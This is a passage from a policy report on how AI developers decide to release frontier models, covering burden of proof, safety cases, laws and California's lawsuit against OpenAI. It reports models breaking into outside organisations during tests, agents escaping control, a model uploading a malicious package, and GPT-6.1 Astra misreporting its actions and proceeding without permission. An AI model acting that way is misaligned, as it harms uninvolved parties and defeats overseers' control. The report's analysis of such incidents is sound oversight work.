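|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face's data-processing systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week earlier |
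| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | Broke into one company | Meta blamed a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal |

Models from four developers broke into eight organisations, none of which had agreed to take part in a test. Some of the damage could have spread further. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, from which programmers all over the world download code.

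Break-ins during private testing can be hard to detect, even though the developer has the records and knows that something might go wrong. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had publicly taken responsibility, and Anthropic found its cases by going back through old tests. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins came from a separate run, they occurred about once in 47,000 runs, and a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. In Google's case, the public learned of the break-ins about four months after they happened.

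It can also be hard to tell whose model was responsible. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, examined attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of agents Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

OpenAI published its encouraging account of the long-running model one day before it announced the Hugging Face break-in. The two announcements don't contradict each other, because the account concerned staff use and the break-in happened during a test. But careful monitoring of staff use had not protected outsiders from the test. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

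These incidents are a serious reason to isolate models better and monitor them more closely during tests, but a poor reason to go straight to public release. A developer that planned to release a model to everyone would still test its hacking skills first, and those tests could still go wrong. Public release would therefore add the risks of misuse without removing those of testing. The imitation computer systems that Williams and colleagues built address the testing risk more directly, because an agent cannot break into a company through a language model that is simulating the internet.

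### Anthropic's waiting period

Staff use carries a further risk when the staff are developing AI, because a model with an undiscovered fault may help build its successor before anyone finds the fault. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a small precaution. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to develop later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that researchers can still use the model for security and alignment work once the company has approved it for internal use.

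Amodei's main concern was that AI systems might improve themselves faster than people could follow, but the wait also gives staff time to examine each model. Revista E&N's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* cites METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents and had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a set of tests at 1.9 times the earlier pace. It thought AI's help with research probably explained much of the acceleration, but was unsure how much.

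Fourteen days would have been long enough to notice the Bing chatbot's hostility or the chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it might not have been long enough to discover GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic, which took hobbyists up to two months. If a model can spend weeks on a single task, its testers may see it finish only one or two such tasks. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days for large advances, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Waiting is less disruptive than it sounds, because staff can continue their research with the previous model.

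Business Today reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Amodei has not withdrawn his claim about a million people, but his company now wants to be able to monitor what they do with a model before it gives them access.

### What only the public adds

Nobody has measured what share of dangerous abilities the limited stages catch, which is q in the earlier calculation of whether a delay is worthwhile. The cases from 2026 give a rough idea. Mythos Preview's hacking, Mythos 5's help with biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra's hacking and the long-running model's persistence in evading restrictions were all found before any public release of the model concerned. If these four were a fair sample of dangerous abilities, the chance of catching the next one would be five in six, according to the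 formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for a developer's good record.

The abilities on the list are not a fair sample. Developers and governments were already looking for help with hacking and biological weapons, so they were most likely to find those abilities. An ability that everyone has missed cannot appear on the list. Five in six is therefore probably too high for unforeseen abilities, and even that rate would leave one in six undiscovered.

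Williams and colleagues came closer to a proper measurement of what the public release of GPT-5.4 had added. They searched real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The search could detect only behaviour that appeared in at least about three in 100,000 answers, and a service that gives a billion answers a day could produce nearly 30,000 examples a day of something slightly rarer. The search also covered only misbehaviour, so a surprising new skill would not have counted unless the model misused it.

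Wider use may also expose weak safeguards, as happened with Fable 5. But Anthropic learned of that weakness through Amazon, which was already a partner, so it might have learned the same thing by giving its partners a few more days with the finished product.

The clearest advantage of a public release over a limited one is that it shows what people want to do with a model, as GPT-3's customers and the photo craze did, and what happens to those people over time. A two-week trial can't show whether people come to depend on a chatbot for company.

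Much of this knowledge is about people rather than any particular model, so a developer can gather it from a model too weak to do great harm. For example, spammers tried to misuse GPT-3 before GPT-4 was released. The public can keep using the older model while staff, outside evaluators and selected customers examine its successor.

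## Who should decide when a model is released, and on what evidence?

Keeping an older model in public use while specialists examine its successor only postpones the release decision. Eventually someone has to declare the examination finished, and at the end of 2026 that is usually the company that built the model. Its evidence will be incomplete, so a lot depends on what the company does when the evidence is inconclusive.

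### The burden of proof

Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts and see nothing wrong. They have no evidence that the model is dangerous, but they haven't shown that it is safe either. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This model would be released if critics had to prove it dangerous to stop it, but not if the developer had to prove it safe first.

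Strictly requiring proof of danger to stop a release, or proof of safety to allow one, doesn't work for unforeseen capabilities. Nobody can produce evidence of an ability that nobody has thought of, so the first rule would never stop a release because of one. Requiring proof of safety would stop every release, because nobody can prove that a model has no such ability.

A sensible standard of proof depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that releasing a model now will cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of releasing it now rather than after more study. Release is the better choice on average if

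(1 − p) × B > p × H

which simplifies to

p < B / (B + H)

Who should have to prove their case depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefit. If the harm would be a tenth as large as the benefit, release makes sense even at a 90% chance of harm, and it is fair to ask the critics for proof. If the harm would be 10,000 times as large, release makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about one in 10,000, and the developer should have to make the case. A company could reasonably face the lenient standard for a new voice feature and the strict one for a model that might help somebody make a virus.

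Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, thought the company was drifting towards the lenient standard for everything. He was responding to its March 2025 statement, which linked the caution over GPT-2 to a belief that AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of the statement but objected to this account of GPT-2, whose release he had helped to plan. He said none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

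Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the statement made concerns look alarmist and implied that people should "just keep shipping" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

The public record supports Brundage on how OpenAI released GPT-2, but outsiders can't check what its staff were thinking. He infers his charge about the burden of proof from the tone of OpenAI's statement, where the company also said it might restrict a model to trusted users if the risks became unacceptable.

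OpenAI's formal rules were also stricter than the statement sounded. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the following month, required sufficient safeguards before the company deployed any system with "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level it required them during development as well. Under these rules, somebody has to find that a model has a dangerous ability before the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

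OpenAI's framework tracks an ability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion is close to what this report calls dangerous on first use. OpenAI had therefore accepted by April 2025 that it should not wait for users to reveal certain dangers. But nobody can measure an ability they haven't thought of, so the framework's strictest protections don't cover the abilities that release is meant to reveal.

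### The company as judge

Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Those executives also run the business, which earns money from releases. They must estimate how much a release will teach them, and outsiders have no good way to check the estimate beforehand. Even an honest executive may overestimate how much a release will teach when it will also bring in sales. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it gave more weight to the users who liked it than to the expert testers who had doubts.

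OpenAI has since shown that it can decide against a release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Altman treated the decision as fairly ordinary, since the model would not have been good for users. This is a weak test of the conflict of interest, because a model that deceives its customers is bad for sales as well as dangerous. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

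Outside assessors can reduce the conflict. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

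Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The assessors' first work also concerns training and internal use. They can act as a check on OpenAI by telling the public that it has misjudged something, but OpenAI still decides what to release.

### Waiting while others race

A developer that waits may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. At the DealBook Summit, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach to safety was sound. He said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," he added, according to TheWrap.

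Competition can also reduce what the public gains when one company delays a release. In the earlier example, a limited stage worth $100 million justified up to five weeks of delay. If there is an even chance that a competitor will release a model with the same ability anyway, the stage is worth only about half as much and justifies at most two and a half weeks. The competitor can make the same calculation about OpenAI, so each company's haste gives the other a reason to hurry, even if neither knows whether the other's model has the ability.

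OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. By September 2026, Business Today reported, Altman was warning that competitive pressure must not push AI's abilities ahead of the industry's capacity to understand and monitor them. That same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called "a real competitive cost".

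Competition puts developers who delay a release at a disadvantage, but they can still choose to wait. That disadvantage is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, though it gives little reason to think an early release will teach anybody much. A company that releases a model mainly to keep up with competitors should give that as its reason.

### People who never agreed

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". His claim that no other industry would be allowed to do this goes too far, because drug companies also sell products before anyone has discovered their rarer dangers. But drug companies need a regulator's approval first, and patients get a label listing the known risks.

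ChatGPT's users choose to use it, although they can hardly give informed consent to an ability that its developer doesn't know about. Other people can be affected without having chosen to take part: Grok altered women's photographs whether or not the women used it, and Hugging Face had not agreed to join OpenAI's test. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objected that the public should not have to bear the burden of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

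In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects become known only when society uses it. Asking everyone affected for consent is usually impractical, so he proposes 16 conditions that together would make such an experiment acceptable. Three are particularly relevant to releasing a model.

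One condition for releasing a model in order to learn something is that there is no other reasonable way to learn it. A public release can meet this condition if the developer wants to learn how people behave, but it often fails if the developer wants to know whether the model is good at hacking, because staff and outside specialists can find that out without a release.

Those running the experiment must also be able and willing to adapt or stop it. Developers can change or withdraw a hosted model, but not weights they have released openly. It is harder to judge in advance whether they will be willing, especially once customers depend on the model, so it would help if they announced before a release what discoveries would make them withdraw it.

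Van de Poel's third relevant condition is approval by democratically legitimate bodies, which replaces individual consent because nobody can collect it. OpenAI has endorsed something similar. Its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but admitted that OpenAI didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

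### What the law requires

Developers do not need government approval to release a general-purpose model in the European Union, California or New York. The laws there mostly require them to assess risks, publish or submit their findings, and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks they find and protect the weights from theft. After release, they must report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice commit to reporting incidents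 within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to sending the Commission a safety report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but it does not license models before release.

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year the state enacted SB 53, which the law firm Jenner & Block called the first American law regulating developers of frontier models in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, no later than the release of each new frontier model, a report summarising their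 assessment of it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

These deadlines speed up reporting once the developer knows about an incident, but they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. Under SB 53, a developer that takes two months to notice an incident still has 15 days to report it. The law's definition of an incident also leaves out most of the discoveries described here. If users discover an unexpected and alarming skill in a model, the developer generally doesn't have to report it as an incident until something worse happens.

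Private testing is also a difficulty, because the break-ins of 2026 involved models not yet released, or versions without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal use when the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

### California's lawsuit

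California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two laws that were not written with AI in mind, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

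California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agrees, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it could have learned of the risk only through experience. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable.

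The attorney general, Rob Bonta, referred to 80 known incidents. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, explained that these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the ordered changes and the loss of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

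No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, saying that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The case is about testing, so a victory for California would not settle how much evidence a developer needs before a public release. Other states have challenged the released product. At least eight were already suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. Such an order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but only after millions of people had been using the product for years.

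### What OpenAI has conceded

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI now prepared "safety cases" before certain training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, where Brundage had accused OpenAI of failing to put it.

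In guidelines published on 29 September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, noted that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not the release of the finished model. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run. Mowshowitz wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto too. He also worried about listing risks and answering them one by one, which does nothing about a risk missing from the list.

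On 18 November OpenAI extended the principle to model releases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and access for outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, which gives a role to people outside the company's management but not to anyone outside OpenAI.

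The essay of 30 November went further by asking every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how reliably people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving. This partly addresses the worry about systems that behave well until nobody can correct them, since good behaviour alone would no longer be enough to pass the threshold.

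OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Perplexity is averaged over a lot of text, so it is a poor guide to whether a model has acquired a particular dangerous skill. Diario TI reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reported that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The essay did not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

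OpenAI has therefore accepted, in principle, the main objection to gradual release for dangers that people can identify. It no longer proposes to wait for harm before restraining a model that might be very good at hacking, and it has accepted delays to its own work as a result. It has conceded much less about dangers that nobody has identified. A safety case can still help with those if it covers how widely the developer will release the model at first, how the developer will watch for surprises and how quickly it can shut the model down. Nobody has to guess the ability in advance to make those arguments, and an outside body could check them before release.
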